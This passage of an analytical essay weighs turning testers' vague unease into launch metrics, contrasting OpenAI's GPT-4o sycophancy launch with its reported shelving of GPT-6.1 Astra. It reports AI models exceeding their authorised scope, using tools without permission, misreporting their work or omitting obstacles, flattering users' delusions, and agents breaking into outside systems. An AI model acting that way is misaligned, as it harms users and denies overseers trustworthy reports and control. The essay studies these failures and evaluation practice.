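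A company can avoid a numerical threshold by blocking a launch until someone has answered every written dissent, or until a second tester has tried to reproduce the behaviour that worried a reviewer. Anyone can check whether these steps have happened. But the company still needs a way to judge the answers or the tester's findings, and managers are then likely to ask how often the behaviour occurs.

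### The case against it

Opponents of conversion are more concerned with what the number measures:

1. A tester's unease often concerns a property that nobody has named.
2. A metric measures a named property, so the person who builds it has to choose one.
3. If that person chooses the wrong property, the model may pass.
4. People will then treat the pass as an answer, and the warning will be closed without anyone having examined it.

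This might have happened with the GPT-4o launch if OpenAI had responded to the complaints about tone by measuring how formal or long the answers were. The update might have passed while still endorsing users' delusions, and managers would then have been more confident in the launch than if they had measured nothing. The short, cheerful questions that one engineer wrote in the example would have had the same effect.

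Lambert quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." Bezos says people have usually collected the data correctly but measured the wrong thing. This is a businessman's rule of thumb. Clinicians' unease about sick children was informative, but most of the alarms were false. Still, when a tester disagrees with a metric, there is good reason to check what the metric covers.

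Testing a model on more tasks won't address a tester's worry if none of the tasks resembles the situation that prompted it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing a new set of evaluations and a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, objects to drawing qualitative conclusions about alignment from quantitative tests of mundane use.

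The first premise is the weakest, because nobody has counted how often testers' unease concerns something without a name, and the GPT-4o case is a poor example. Sycophancy was a familiar research topic by 2025, and Lambert notes that OpenAI's Model Spec already said its models shouldn't be sycophantic. The hands-on testers apparently hadn't connected the change in tone with sycophancy, and an interview might have helped them do so.

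The argument is therefore much stronger against turning unease into a number early than against doing so at all. If a manager asks for a score as soon as a tester says "it feels off", the tester has to guess what the score should measure. After a successful interview, the tester can describe the behaviour, and an engineer can check any proposed test against the original logs. If the interview doesn't identify the property behind the unease, a metric would probably do more harm than good, and the company should keep the warning in words while someone investigates.

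### Sending the original words with the number

Supporters of conversion can reply that managers don't have to choose between the two forms. In the example, the slide with the A/B result could also have this entry:

> The new version gave in to an upset user in 3 of 6 long conversations. In one, it advised the tester not to resign that night, but stopped mentioning the risks at turn 23 and offered to write the resignation letter at turn 26. Nobody has tried the old version yet. The tester estimates a 55% chance that the update caused this behavior.

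A manager can compare the 55% with other risks, and an engineer can tell from the description whether a later test covers the same behaviour.

The words may also make the number more memorable. The 2022 version of *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* reports that people recalled statistics better when prompted to associate them with a context. A tester's description could provide such a context, although a launch meeting is very different from a memory experiment.

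It is less clear whether managers would give the description enough weight. In the experiments on quantification fixation, participants who saw words beside numbers leaned towards the numbers, but the words and numbers described different attributes, such as an employee's loyalty and potential. The main experiments didn't test showing people the same concern in both forms. A busy manager might notice only the "55%", especially if somebody later copies it into a summary without the description.

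Presentation can help a little. When a presenter can't quantify one side, Chicago Booth's *To sway someone's decision, use numbers* recommends stressing that side's magnitude. The tester could do this by adding that some users might lose a job they can't get back. After the targeted evaluation, the company should report the results for both versions out of the same total, such as "12 of 50 against 3 of 50". People compare these more easily than "24% against 3 of 50", and they can see how many conversations the test included.

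### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra contrasts with the GPT-4o launch. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. Its decision to drop the plan became public on 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal's report.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had become more capable at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. But it sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Its accounts to users of what it had done were also less reliable.

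These faults may be related to the improvement, because a model that pushes through obstacles will finish more tasks but may also push through a restriction the user wanted it to respect. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off". Jain also said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting its work to users. OpenAI therefore seems to have applied a blocking criterion whose threshold reflected a trade-off.

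| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work |
| Evidence for the concern | Some testers' impressions | Internal tests, with earlier models for comparison |
| Evidence for launching | Good offline evaluations and A/B results | Better performance on complex tasks |
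| Decision | Launch | Shelve |

In April 2025 OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy. By 2026 it had names for the behaviours that worried it, tests for them and earlier models to compare with. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had already covered whether that model stayed within its authorised scope. The two decisions are what we would expect if a concern can stop a launch only when it has been measured.

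The public evidence for this is thin, however. None of the published accounts gives a failure rate, the threshold the model missed, or the number of tests. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that OpenAI hadn't publicly defined "scope" and "authorisation". Baronchelli added that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. It is also unclear whether the concern began with the test results or with someone's bad feeling, which they then checked against the data. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* says that researchers flagged problematic behaviour during testing, which could describe either.

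OpenAI's circumstances had also changed. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, they had also broken into Australia's public health insurance system and targeted American government websites. Another model that exceeded its authority would have embarrassed the company, particularly after it had called for the whole industry to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that Florida's attorney general was suing OpenAI and that a Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents later that week. Executives in that position might have stopped the launch because of a few testers' impressions.

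There was also pressure to launch, because OpenAI's developer conference was about to begin and Anthropic released a new model on the day the news came out. But a model that breaks into other people's systems is more obviously dangerous than one that flatters its users, so the severity of the concern could explain the different decisions even if the way it was presented had no effect.

OpenAI's later release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that measuring a fault isn't enough to stop a launch. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work. This resembles one of the faults that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may have been milder, or OpenAI may have judged its safeguards to be better by then. Without the rates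 and thresholds for both models, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied the same standard.

OpenAI plans to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, investigate what went wrong and use further training to reward the correct behaviour. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the problem's cause. A future model could pass every test of scope and still exceed its authority in a situation the tests don't cover.
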